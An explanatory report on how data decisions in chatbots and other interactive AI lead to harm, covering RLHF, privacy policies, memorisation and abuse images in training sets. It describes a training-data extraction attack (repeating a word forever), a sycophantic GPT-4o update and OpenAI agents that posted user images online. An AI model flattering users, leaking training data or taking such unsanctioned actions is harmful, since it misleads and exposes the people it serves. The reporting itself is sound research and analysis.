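# How Data Collection, Labelling and User Feedback Lead to Harm in Interactive AI Systems

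## The stages between a data decision and a harmed user

An interactive AI system is a product that people talk to or work with turn by turn, such as a chatbot, a voice assistant, a companion app or a coding agent. Companies build these products from large collections of text, images and human judgements, and many keep collecting data from users after launch. Data governance means the rules, responsibilities and checks for deciding what to collect, how to label it, whose opinion counts and what goes into the next round of training. It also covers who answers for those decisions when a user is harmed.

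The AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, generally requires providers to let people know when they are dealing with a machine, so the European Commission (2026) had to define which AI systems count as interactive. Under its guidelines, an interactive system must exchange information or actions with people in both directions, without a human go-between. Chatbots, voice assistants, AI companions and coding agents qualify, but spam filters, recommender systems and tools that only auto-complete code do not.

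A spam filter is a classifier that sorts each email into one of two categories, and its owner can count how often it is wrong. A chatbot writes a new answer every time, and many different answers to a question about a rash might be acceptable, so the developer has to ask people which ones are good. Users also write back to a chatbot. A click on "not spam" gives the company one piece of information about one email, whereas a conversation can include a diagnosis, a home address and a verdict on the previous answer, all of which can become training data.

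### How developers train a chatbot

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___", where the model has to guess the missing word. The model starts as a huge set of numbers, and its early guesses are close to random. Over millions of sentences, the training software adjusts the numbers so that more likely words score higher. Even SmolLM3, a small open model, was trained on 11.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, mathematics and code, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). OpenAI gets its text from the public internet, partner companies, and its users, trainers and researchers. It increasingly adds synthetic text generated by its own models. It filters out hate speech, adult content, spam and sites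 that compile personal information.

A pretrained model can continue a text, but it makes a poor assistant because it may well respond to a question with more questions. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on example conversations with ideal answers. People or existing models write those answers, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Trainers for the first ChatGPT could already consult model-written suggestions while composing their replies, according to the company's 2022 launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT*.

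Comparing answers is quicker than writing good ones. For the first ChatGPT, OpenAI took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked a model-written message at random, generated several alternatives and had the trainers rank them. A second model, the reward model, learns from these rankings, called preference data, to predict which answer people would prefer. It can then score answers that nobody has ranked. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more likely. A limited set of human rankings, including any quirks in it, therefore influences many answers that no person has read.

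OpenAI now combines several reward signals for things such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight developers give each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

### One message, followed through the stages

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to write to her landlord, who has kept her deposit. She includes her name and address.

At capture, the company decides whether to keep the conversation for training. For individual ChatGPT users, it may do so unless they have opted out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*; for business customers the default is the other way round. There is a catch for people who have opted out. If the tenant clicks thumbs-down because the letter cites the wrong law, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, and her address is in it. (The company says it takes steps to reduce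 the personal information in its training sets.)

The next stage is labelling, in which the developer pays people, called raters, to label data or judge answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models describes such workers, whom the company engages through data-work platforms to select preferred answers and test for safety. In our example, the developer shows raters the tenant's request with two draft letters. One is confident and threatens legal action. The other warns that deposit rules vary by place and asks where the tenant lives. If the labelling guidelines, the written instructions for raters, don't mention legal caution, raters may well go by tone.

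Suppose three of five raters prefer the confident letter. The developer must combine the five judgments into one training signal, a step known as aggregation. A simple majority vote discards the two dissenting judgments, though those raters may have known something about tenancy law. The reward model then learns to score confident letters higher, and RLHF makes such letters more common, possibly on subjects unrelated to deposits.

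Before release, the developer tests the new version. OpenAI's tests include standard test sets, hands-on trials by its own experts, safety evaluations and a small A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions and behaviour with those of users on the old one. A confident but wrong letter could do well in the A/B test, because the next tenant is pleased with it and clicks thumbs-up. She learns that it was wrong when the landlord's lawyer replies some weeks later, after the test has ended.

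Her click is explicit feedback. Implicit feedback is what a company infers from behaviour, such as whether she copied the letter, asked again or came back the next day. A company can use both in retraining, so the next model learns partly from reactions to the last one. OpenAI collects human feedback for RLHF from trainers, employees, red teamers (testers who try to make a system misbehave) and users whose settings allow it. A tenant who later receives a bad letter cannot know that a gap in the raters' instructions and a three-to-two vote led to it.

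### Four kinds of harm

Data decisions can contribute to harms of several sorts:

- Exposure of private information: a chatbot gives a woman's home address to a stranger who asks about her.
- Harmful or false content: the tenant's letter relies on a statute that does not exist.
- Worse service for some groups: a voice assistant keeps misunderstanding people who speak a dialect that was rare in its training data.
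- Manipulation or dependence: a lonely user sees less of his friends because a companion app keeps urging him to stay and talk.

The sources differ on privacy. OpenAI says its models do not store copies of their training data, while *LLM Harms* (2025), a taxonomy of harms from language models, states that such models routinely memorise sensitive fragments of it. Both can be partly right, because a model stores numbers rather than documents but can still reproduce a passage that occurs often enough in its training data. OpenAI's own account supports this explanation. The company removes duplicates to lower the risk of repetition, and it concedes that ChatGPT may sometimes give out personal information about people whose details appear many times on the public internet.

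False content has been a known weakness since ChatGPT's launch, when OpenAI's launch post listed plausible-sounding but incorrect answers among its limitations. Unequal service can begin with a well-meant filter. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that automated cleaning tools sometimes flag legitimate text in African American English and drop it from the training set. It is a plausible inference that the missing text leads to worse answers, and Anthropic acknowledges of its own models that "output quality varies by language". On dependence, the European Commission says that users may form emotional attachments to AI companions, and that a single notice that they are talking to a machine will probably not be enough.

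### Data cascades

A data cascade is a data fault that grows through later stages of development and that teams discover late, sometimes during model evaluation and often only after release. The idea comes from *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021). Between May and July 2020, these Google researchers interviewed 53 practitioners: 23 in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in Nigeria, Kenya, Ghana and Uganda. The practitioners were applying AI to problems such as cancer diagnosis, lending, landslides and poaching. Of the 53, 92% had met at least one cascade, and 45.3% reported two or more in a given project. The researchers traced the cascades to four causes, and many interviewees had met more than one of them.

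| Cause | Share of interviewees | A case from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Real-world conditions messier than the training data | 54.7% | Weather shifted a roadside camera, and the model missed traffic violations |
| Developers lacked expertise in the subject | 43.4% | Patrollers rejected a model's predicted poaching sites; most real attacks were missing from its data |
| Conflicting rewards for developers, experts and data collectors | 32.1% | A health worker on a flat salary lost the motivation to collect good data |
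| Poor documentation between organisations | 20.8% | A medical robotics team lost four months of data after collaborators changed its structure |

Sambasivan (2021) notes that trouble often starts when a team defines and collects its data, and that some of the resulting problems took two to three years to surface. Data work is neglected partly because new models bring publications and jobs, while careful data work is hard to track and earns little credit.

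The 92% figure is the share of interviewees who described at least one cascade, not the share of AI projects that fail or of users who come to harm. The researchers recruited through developer communities, professional networks and personal contacts, and they asked directly about the upstream and downstream effects of data, so practitioners who had problems to report may be over-represented. The study did not test whether repairing a faulty dataset and retraining the model would make the problem go away. Only five of the 53 interviewees worked mainly on language, and the closest system to a chatbot was an interactive writing tool for students. Its engineer had not considered how it would treat low-income students or those with a different style of written English.

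Unlike test scores, interviews can show how a fault progresses, including who noticed it, how late, and why nobody had looked earlier. Interviews are weaker support for another of the paper's conclusions, that early care would have prevented most cascades. Some cases suggest that it can help, such as that of an aquaculture team that rescued a large dataset because its field notes recorded the time of a lunch break. But a handful of good outcomes cannot establish how many of the bad ones were avoidable.

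More recent interviews complicate that conclusion. For *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners in nine organisations between April and June 2026, and heard that faults spread even where development practices are mature. The reasons are partly technical and partly organisational. Once a model has been trained, a fault in its data shows up as odd behaviour, with no faulty record to point to. One participant called this a "pixel to torque" problem: when a self-driving car does the wrong thing, engineers struggle to tell whether the camera image, the training data or the model's internals caused it. Teams are also responsible for a single data source, model or check, and nobody is responsible for how these connect, so a defect can pass through several stages that each look correct.

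Some faults don't involve a training set. One participant described a coding agent whose stored memory had become corrupted. It responded strangely until someone cleared the memory and reloaded the code. Only three of the 16 participants discussed agent memory in any depth, and nine worked on automotive and safety-critical AI. Gopinath and colleagues explain why faults are hard to trace better than the 2021 study did, but they give no better estimate of how common the faults are.

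Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe a cascade further from the training data, among the parts of a finished product: the model, its instructions, safety filters, memory and the databases it searches. Different companies often control these parts. They imagine an employee who writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed" to a workplace support chatbot. A database supplies her recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside AI service classifies the case as a mental health crisis, and the language model receives a crisis plan and writes a therapeutic reply. Her moment of stress is now a high-priority case with a formal report on file. Testing each part separately could miss the problem, because it lies in how the parts combine.

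The example is invented, and the paper contains no measurements. But the example is consistent with OpenAI's account of a 2025 update to its GPT-4o model. The update combined changes that had each looked beneficial, yet the resulting model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of truth or their interests. If harm can arise this way, blaming "bad data" may be premature.

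Harm to users can begin in data decisions, in a product's instructions or design, or in misuse. One workable test of whether a data decision was a cause is whether better data would have prevented the harm with the same instructions, design and user. A single harm can have several causes, so the shares attributed to each need not add up to 100%. For example, clearer guidelines for raters might have prevented the tenant's bad letter, but so might a line in the chatbot's instructions telling it to ask where she lives. Neither set of interviews can establish how much harm begins in data decisions, because nobody in them ran this test.

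## Collecting data from users: consent, purpose and retention

When the tenant asks a chatbot about her deposit, the company can keep her words, the lease she uploads, her thumbs-down and, if she speaks, her voice. It then has to decide what it may do with this data and how long to keep it. *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, by King, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford (2025), compares how six US developers handle these decisions. The researchers read 28 policies, FAQs and notices from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, most as they stood in May 2025. Such documents show what a company allows itself to do, which may differ from what it does. Several are so vague that the researchers had to infer a practice from what the document left out.

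### What to record

Developers argue that real conversations teach a model things that other data can't. OpenAI says they make its models more accurate, safer and better at users' own problems. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) says more specifically that chats help the company's abuse detectors catch scams while flagging fewer harmless conversations. Microsoft says they teach its models regional languages and cultural references. These benefits are plausible, since a paid tester who invents a dispute over a rental deposit probably won't misspell the landlord's name or forget to mention the broken window, as a real user might. But none of the three companies quantifies the benefits, so outsiders can't weigh them against the loss of privacy.

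Companies also have reason to collect data from their own users because new web data is getting harder to obtain. King and colleagues report that developers have already scraped most of the English-language web they can reach, and that more sites now block their crawlers.

One reason to record less is how much people disclose in conversation. A form might record that someone has HIV, but King and colleagues point out that in a chat the same person may explain that the infection came from intravenous drug use. Some companies limit how they use or store such data. Apple does not train its AI on user data, and Proton, a privacy-focused software company, keeps no logs of chats with its assistant. However, a developer with no logs will struggle to investigate a complaint about a bad answer.

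Microsoft does not train on the contents of uploaded files, but it may train on voice recordings and on images after blurring the faces. Amazon and Google allow themselves to train on uploaded files.

### Opt-in or opt-out

An opt-in rule lets a company train on a conversation only if the user has agreed, while an opt-out rule lets it train unless the user has objected. Most people never change a default setting, so opt-out brings in far more data, and probably a broader mix of users than the enthusiasts who would volunteer. But a user's failure to opt out is weak evidence of consent, because the company cannot tell users who approve from those who have never seen the setting.

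King and colleagues count all six developers as training on consumer chats by default. For Amazon, they relied on a notice in the Nova assistant's chat window, because the company's privacy policy does not mention AI training. In September 2026, *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reported that most major chatbots still trained on consumer conversations by default. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) listed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI as collecting conversations to improve their responses.

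Anthropic was the last of the six to switch. Until 2025 it trained on consumer chats only if the user had explicitly agreed. On 28 August 2025 it announced that it would ask every user of its Free, Pro and Max plans to choose whether to allow this, including those who use its coding agent, Claude Code, through these plans. Existing users had until 28 September, later extended to 8 October, after which they could not keep using Claude without choosing. The change covered new chats and any old ones that users resumed.

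Anthropic presented this as giving users a choice. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025), written for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to terms of service, describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. The design of the pop-up supports Wheeler's reading. *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default*, a notice from India's institute of chartered accountants (ICAI), reports that the pop-up had a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller training switch already set to "On". Users who pressed "Accept" without changing the switch therefore agreed to training. Two equally prominent buttons, with neither preselected, would have required users to choose without steering them towards either option.

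Opting out can also cover less than users expect. At OpenAI, it applies only to new conversations. As of March 2026, switching off training in ChatGPT did not switch it off in Sora, the company's video service, although a request through OpenAI's privacy portal covered both. Wheeler notes that Anthropic, too, may still process some content from people who have opted out. King and colleagues criticise the label on ChatGPT's switch, "Improve the model for everyone", as an appeal to guilt.

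Unlike consumers, business customers generally have their chats excluded from training by default. This weakens any claim that companies must train on a product's own users' chats to make it good, though business customers do benefit from models trained on consumers' chats.

The table sets out the six developers' terms as King and colleagues found them, with later changes at Anthropic and OpenAI.

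| Developer | Can consumers opt out of training? | How long it keeps chats | Under-18s | Personal details removed before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Not specified | Indefinitely | Unclear | Not stated |
| Anthropic | Yes | 30 days, or five years if the user allows training | No accounts | Filters or obscures sensitive data |
| Google | Yes, but the route is unclear | 18 months by default; three years if a person has reviewed the chat | Trains on 13- to 18-year-olds' chats only if they opt in | Not stated |
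| Meta | No clear route | No fixed limit | Accounts from 13; no exclusion stated | Not stated |
| Microsoft | Yes | Not indefinitely | Does not train on signed-in under-18s | Names, phone numbers, addresses and other identifiers |
| OpenAI | Yes | Some indefinitely; Temporary Chats for 30 days | Accounts from 13; no exclusion stated | Account details, names, contact details and account numbers |

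### Using data for a second purpose

Purpose limitation is the principle that a company should use data only for the purpose it collected them for. Large platforms have an incentive to interpret it loosely, because they already hold years of searches, photos and posts. Microsoft trains AI models on data from its Bing search engine, its MSN news site and people's interactions with its ads. Meta uses posts, photos and captions from its social networks but excludes private messages. The case for reuse is that the data already exist and that no company can foresee every product it will build. The objection is that people chose what to disclose with the original use in mind.

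The South Korean chatbot Lee Luda is a well-known example of data collection going wrong. Its developer, the Seoul start-up Scatter Lab, ran two apps, Science of Love and TextAt. Users uploaded private conversations from KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging service, and the app estimated how the other person felt. That person might never have heard of the app. The sign-up terms listed "new service development" among the uses of the data.

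Scatter Lab then used about 9.4 billion of these messages, from some 600,000 users, to train Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. Luda picked its replies from a store of about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties. The company released Luda on Facebook Messenger in December 2020, and about 750,000 people talked to it within weeks. Some of them received what looked like strangers' real names and addresses. Scatter Lab withdrew the bot in January 2021, when it was also facing an outcry over the bot's hateful remarks about minorities.

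In April 2021 South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, then a little over $90,000. The commission found that a line about new services did not amount to consent to build a chatbot, because people seeking relationship advice could not have expected that use. The company had not deleted or encrypted names, phone numbers and addresses in the messages before training. It had collected data on roughly 200,000 children under 14 without a parent's consent. It had also posted 1,431 of the messages, still containing 22 people's given names, on GitHub, a public code-sharing site.

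Better filtering would have prevented only some of this harm. If Scatter Lab had removed every name and address, Luda could not have repeated them to strangers, but it would still have answered with sentences that women had written to their partners.

### How long to keep it

Developers keep conversations to train later models, investigate abuse and check quality. Anthropic changed its terms to extend retention from 30 days to five years for users who allow training, and said that longer retention supports model development and safety work. The five-year period also applies to feedback, such as a thumbs-down. Anthropic excludes conversations that users delete from future training, but it can't remove them from models already trained on them.

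Hackers, lawyers and police also seek out old conversations, which over the years add up to a detailed file on a person's life. King and colleagues conclude that all six developers appear to keep at least some chat data indefinitely, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks, although the paper's comparison lists only Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as doing so. The most likely explanation for the difference is that a company can delete ordinary chats on schedule and still keep those it has flagged.

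Developers do not entirely control how long they retain user data. In 2025 a US court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, and OpenAI warned on its help pages that legal developments might affect how long it kept data. The order would not have affected data that OpenAI had never recorded.

Amazon's handling of children's voice recordings shows that keeping data by default can harm users even without a leak. Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, records what a person says after the wake word and transcribes it. More than 800,000 children under 13 had their own Alexa profiles. In May 2023, the US government filed a complaint on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. It alleged that Amazon kept children's recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked it to delete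 them, and that it then deleted the audio but sometimes kept the transcripts.

Amazon justified keeping the recordings partly by the need to improve speech recognition. This argument has some merit, because children speak differently from adults, and an assistant trained on few children's voices will misunderstand children more often. The FTC argued that Amazon kept the recordings because they were valuable for training Alexa to understand children, and that in doing so it overrode parents' right to have them erased. Amazon denied breaking the law but settled, agreeing to pay $25 million and delete inactive child profiles, so no court tested the allegations. The alleged harm was a loss of control over the recordings, whether or not a stranger had heard them.

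A developer can improve speech recognition without storing data permanently. It could ask some parents for recordings, use them for a set period, and then delete the audio and transcripts together.

### Children and sensitive subjects

Excluding children is the simplest policy, and Anthropic accepts no users under 18. At the time of King and colleagues' study, the company did not verify ages at sign-up, so the rule depended on children telling the truth about their age. Google, by contrast, opened its Gemini chatbot to under-13s in May 2025.

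The Stanford researchers conclude that four of the six developers appear to train on children's chats, but the evidence is uneven. Google requires teenagers to opt in. For Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, the researchers reasoned that a company that admits teenagers and mentions no exception for them probably treats their chats like anyone else's. This inference is reasonable, but the companies could confirm or refute it. The paper's text and table are also inconsistent on whether Amazon admits teenagers at all.

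Checking ages creates its own privacy risk, because a company may have to collect faces or identity documents from adults to keep children's data out of its training data. Since July 2026, Anthropic may ask consumers to confirm their age or identity, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* reports that these checks can involve biometric data. Storing the data collected for age checks separately and deleting it quickly would limit the risk.

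Sensitive subjects, such as health, sexuality, religion and money, are harder to handle separately because they come up in the middle of other conversations. In January 2026 Anthropic added a health data policy, but it covers only people in US states with health data laws who connect a health app to Claude. Someone who types her symptoms into a chat seems to fall under the general terms. OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* puts part of the burden on users by asking them not to enter sensitive information they "would not want reviewed or used". That is honest advice, but people who ask a chatbot about a rash, a debt or a divorce can't get help without describing it.

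A developer could leave whole conversations on subjects such as health out of training, but its model might then become worse at answering the questions where a bad answer does the most damage. Asking users for separate permission when a conversation turns to health would preserve some of that data with better consent.

### What to remove before training

Most developers that describe how they clean chat data first unlink chats from user accounts. They may then search the text for personal details. In May 2025, only Microsoft told users that it removed specific identifiers from their chats, and King and colleagues recommend that all developers do at least this. OpenAI has since released Privacy Filter, a small model that finds and masks names, contact details and similar items in text. OpenAI uses a version of it on its own training data.

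The released version of the filter had an F1 score of 96% on a public test set. F1 combines the share of personal details that the filter finds with the share of its detections that are correct. Even a filter that missed only 4% of a million phone numbers would let 40,000 into the training data.

Context is a bigger difficulty, because a chat with every name removed can still identify "the only vet in the village", and a model can infer facts that nobody wrote down. Contractors who review chats for Meta have described seeing details that identified users. Heavy filtering also reduces quality, since it can remove details such as the tenant's city, which determines which deposit rules apply. Replacing her street address with a placeholder but keeping the city is a sensible compromise for her, though it might not be for someone in a very small town.

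### How a model memorises personal details

If a phone number follows the words "call Dr Okafor on" in hundreds of training documents, the model may output that number when a user types those words. Reproducing training data in this way is called memorisation.

Researchers usually measure memorisation by giving a model the opening of a passage from its training data and checking whether it continues word for word. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) ran this test on a family of open models in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They found that memorisation rose steadily with model size, the number of times a passage occurred in the data and the length of the opening. Their largest model, with six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), completed 33% of the test passages when given a 50-token opening and 65% when given 450 tokens. These rates don't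 apply to ordinary text, because the researchers deliberately included many repeated passages. They estimated that the model had memorised at least 1% of its whole training set. The test also misses any passage that a model reproduces in slightly different words.

*Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that models generated a sequence that occurred ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. Deduplication, which removes repeated passages, is therefore an effective defence, and it takes fairly little computation. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reported that it made models emit memorised text about ten times less often. It works less well when a detail recurs in different surroundings. If a user gives her address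 in 40 separate chats, a program that looks for repeated passages may keep all 40 because the rest of the text differs.

Safety training does not reliably stop a chatbot from revealing personal data it has memorised. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually stopped repeating the word and produced other text, some of it copied from its training data. For about $200, they recovered more than 10,000 memorised passages, and 16.9% of the outputs they checked contained memorised personal information. OpenAI has since replaced that model, so the figure does not describe today's ChatGPT, but the attack shows that a chatbot that behaves well in ordinary use can still reveal personal data in response to an unusual request.

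Removing people's personal details from training data helps them but can expose other people's details. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (2025), Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues trained models with and without particular details, such as email addresses. Adding some people's details made the models memorise up to about 7.5 times as much of other people's. When the researchers removed the details they could extract and retrained the model, they could sometimes extract details that they could not before. A developer that retrains a model after a deletion request should therefore test whether it reveals anyone's details, not only those of the person who made the request.

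Differential privacy offers a stronger guarantee. It adds a measured amount of random noise during training so that each example has only a small influence on the model. Google used it to train VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model released in September 2025, and found no detectable memorisation when it prompted the model with 50-token openings from training documents. The method lowered the model's quality, which Google judged comparable to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. The guarantee applies to each stretch of text separately, so a fact that appears in many stretches gets less protection.

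All these experiments used mainly web text or standard research datasets. They show how memorisation works, but not how likely a chatbot is to repeat the tenant's address. The risk is probably small for a detail that occurs once in a deduplicated and filtered dataset.

### Leaks that involve no training

Many exposed conversations were never used for training. In 2025 Google and other search engines listed ChatGPT conversations that users had shared through a link. Users had ticked a box to make these chats discoverable, but many evidently did not understand what this meant, and OpenAI removed the feature after a backlash. King and colleagues found that Amazon also posted shared Nova chats, without users' names, for search engines to index. In August 2025 Forbes reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's chatbot Grok, whose share button created a public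 page.

Weak access controls can also expose users' data. In January 2026, Wired reported that Bondu, which makes AI soft toys, had left more than 50,000 transcripts of children's chats open to anyone who logged in to its web portal with a Google account. Two security researchers found the gap, and the company closed it after they reported it.

Such cases need different remedies from memorisation. Clearer sharing buttons, proper logins and earlier deletion would have hidden a shared chat or protected a child with a talking toy, but opting out of training would not have helped. A company can also take down an exposed page, whereas a memorised detail stays in the model after the original record is deleted.

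The distinction is less clear when training data leak. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had taken 53 images uploaded by ChatGPT users and posted them to image-hosting sites under unlisted links. *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that the agents sent the images from the company's internal training and testing systems. The leak did not require a model to have memorised the images. They were in those systems only because their owners had not opted out of training, so in this case the setting did determine who was exposed.

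Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* that OpenAI had removed account details from the 53 images and said it could not link them back to users. This protects the owners from anyone who finds the images and has no other way to recognise them, but it also leaves OpenAI with no direct way to warn the owners. The company would not say whether the images showed real people, and it was still trying to get some of the images taken down.

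Users seem to be noticing more problems with agents. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, used a language model to pick out 575,000 Reddit posts about AI harms from January 2025 to June 2026, and found growing concern about privacy and security breaches by agents. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male and American, and the posts include fears as well as actual incidents. In a check of 100 posts, about three in ten of those the model had selected were not about AI harms. The trend gives developers a reason to look for such breaches, but they can't use it to estimate how often breaches happen.

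## Collecting data from the web: illegal content, gaps and planted text

Before a chatbot learns from its users, it is trained on more web pages than its developers could read. In Dolma 3, an open training dataset from the Allen Institute for AI, 97% of the available documents come from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages collected by automated software. Wikipedia supplies 0.067%, according to Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*.

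Software does nearly all the work of turning such an archive into training data, but people choose the settings.

| Step | What the software does | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl | Visits pages and stores them | Which sites to visit, and whether to respect requests to stay away |
| Extract | Turns each page's code into plain text | Whether comments and captions count as text |
| Filter | Drops pages that break simple rules, use other languages or score low for quality | The blocked words and sites, the languages, and what "quality" means |
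| Deduplicate | Removes repeats | How alike two texts must be |
| Mix | Combines sources | How much of each source to use |

Filter settings greatly affect which web pages remain in a dataset. Graf and colleagues inserted comments into stored copies of web pages and ran the pages through Dolma 3's filters. The simple rules kept 28.8% of the pages, the English filter kept 40.4% of those, and the quality filter kept 47.1% of the rest, so about one page in 18 passed all three stages. The English filter keeps a page only if a language-detection model classifies it as English with more than 65% confidence, so a tenants' forum whose members switch between English and Yoruba might well be excluded.

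### Abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION, a German non-profit, built LAION-5B for research on models that connect images with text. The dataset had about 5.85 billion entries, each with a caption and a link to an image that Common Crawl had found. LAION did not host the images, so developers downloaded them from the original sites. Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's popular series of image generators, was trained on parts of the dataset.

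In September 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory began searching LAION-5B for child sexual abuse images after a tip from another researcher (Fortune, 2023). He relied mainly on hashes, digital fingerprints of images. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes from known abuse images, and a tool can compare a dataset with these lists without anyone looking at the pictures. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) also describes using classifiers and searching for images similar to known ones. He found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside experts validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*.

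The images entered the dataset through ordinary web crawling. Some came from mainstream social media and popular adult video sites, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. The filters LAION ran before release missed these links.

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and urged everyone with a copy to delete or clean it. In its account of the repair, LAION (2024) complains that it learned of the findings from a Bloomberg journalist a day before publication, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. The complaint has some merit, because an earlier warning would have let LAION act sooner. Stanford did report the image links to child-protection organisations in the US and Canada.

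In August 2024 LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. It had compared the old dataset with 16.2 million hashes from two child-protection organisations, along with Thiel's own list, and removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead, but that bound covers only images those organisations already knew about, since a hash list can't identify new ones. LAION therefore also removed about 65 million entries that combined a very high "unsafe" score with suspicious keywords. A stricter version drops about 176 million. Neither version changes the copies people had already downloaded, though their owners can compare them with the new list and delete any entries missing from it.

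### What the images did to the generators

Stanford's announcement said that popular image generators "are trained directly on" abuse material. Fortune reported that researchers had until then thought generators produced such imagery by combining adult pornography with innocent photos of children. The two explanations are compatible. In a case study published by Partnership on AI (2024), Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, gave both as reasons why Stable Diffusion 1.5 posed an unusually high risk. Thiel examined the dataset but did not train a second generator without the abuse images, so his work can't establish how much those images added to what the model could do.

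Later experiments suggest that removing the illegal images would not have been enough. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested a much broader remedy, removing every picture of a child. For legal and ethical reasons, they checked whether models could still generate a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. The best of more than 20 detection methods found 94% of the pictures of children, which would leave millions undetected in a dataset of billions. Models trained on the filtered data could still produce the stand-in, though they needed a few more attempts than models trained on unfiltered data. Even if the filter had been perfect, anyone able to train the model further could undo the protection.

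These results come from a proxy and fairly small datasets, but they weaken the claim that clean data would have prevented the misuse. The case for removing abuse images still holds, because a dataset that links to them helps keep them in circulation, which harms the children shown in them whatever a model learns.

### Other datasets, and a million false alarms

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* (October 2025) describes nearly 680 images in NudeNet, a set of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to build nudity detectors. The Centre knew or suspected that these images were abusive or otherwise harmful material involving minors, and more than 120 showed identified or known victims. The dataset was meant to help keep abuse material out of products, but it had been available for download since June 2019 and had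 spread some of that material among researchers. Over 250 academic works had cited it, used it or used a classifier trained on it.

In January 2026 Bloomberg reported that Amazon had found hundreds of thousands of suspected child sexual abuse images in data gathered for AI training (*Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training*, carried by The Star, 2026). Amazon had removed the images before training and reported them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for such reports. But Amazon did not say where the images came from, and NCMEC called the reports "inactionable". Without the address of the page, investigators can't look for a child or have the page taken down.

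After people checked the matches, Amazon (2026) reported the results in an April 2026 letter to the US Senate. Of the 1,098,047 items its software had flagged in 2025, 99.60% were false positives and 4,376 were confirmed abuse material. Amazon had set a loose threshold to avoid missing anything. This was sensible for training, since removing a million harmless images from billions makes little difference, but it meant that NCMEC received a huge number of useless reports. Amazon has since retracted the false reports and supplied web addresses for the confirmed images where it had them.

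The reports also misled the public. NCMEC's form had a single "Generative AI" box, which Amazon ticked for material found in training data. Newspapers and politicians mistook the resulting surge in reports for a surge in AI-generated abuse imagery. Pfefferkorn points out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that at least 78% of the AI-related reports in the first half of 2025 involved no such imagery. Better records of where the data came from and what was done to it (its provenance) would have helped investigators and statisticians.

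### Missing voices

A scanner can't detect that a group of speakers is missing from a dataset, because there is nothing to flag. Developers usually notice the gap after training, when they compare error rates across groups.

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. On average, the systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. They got at least half the words wrong in more than a fifth of the Black speakers' clips and in fewer than 2% of the white speakers' clips. Someone who dictated a complaint to a landlord and got a transcript with that many errors would have to retype most of it.

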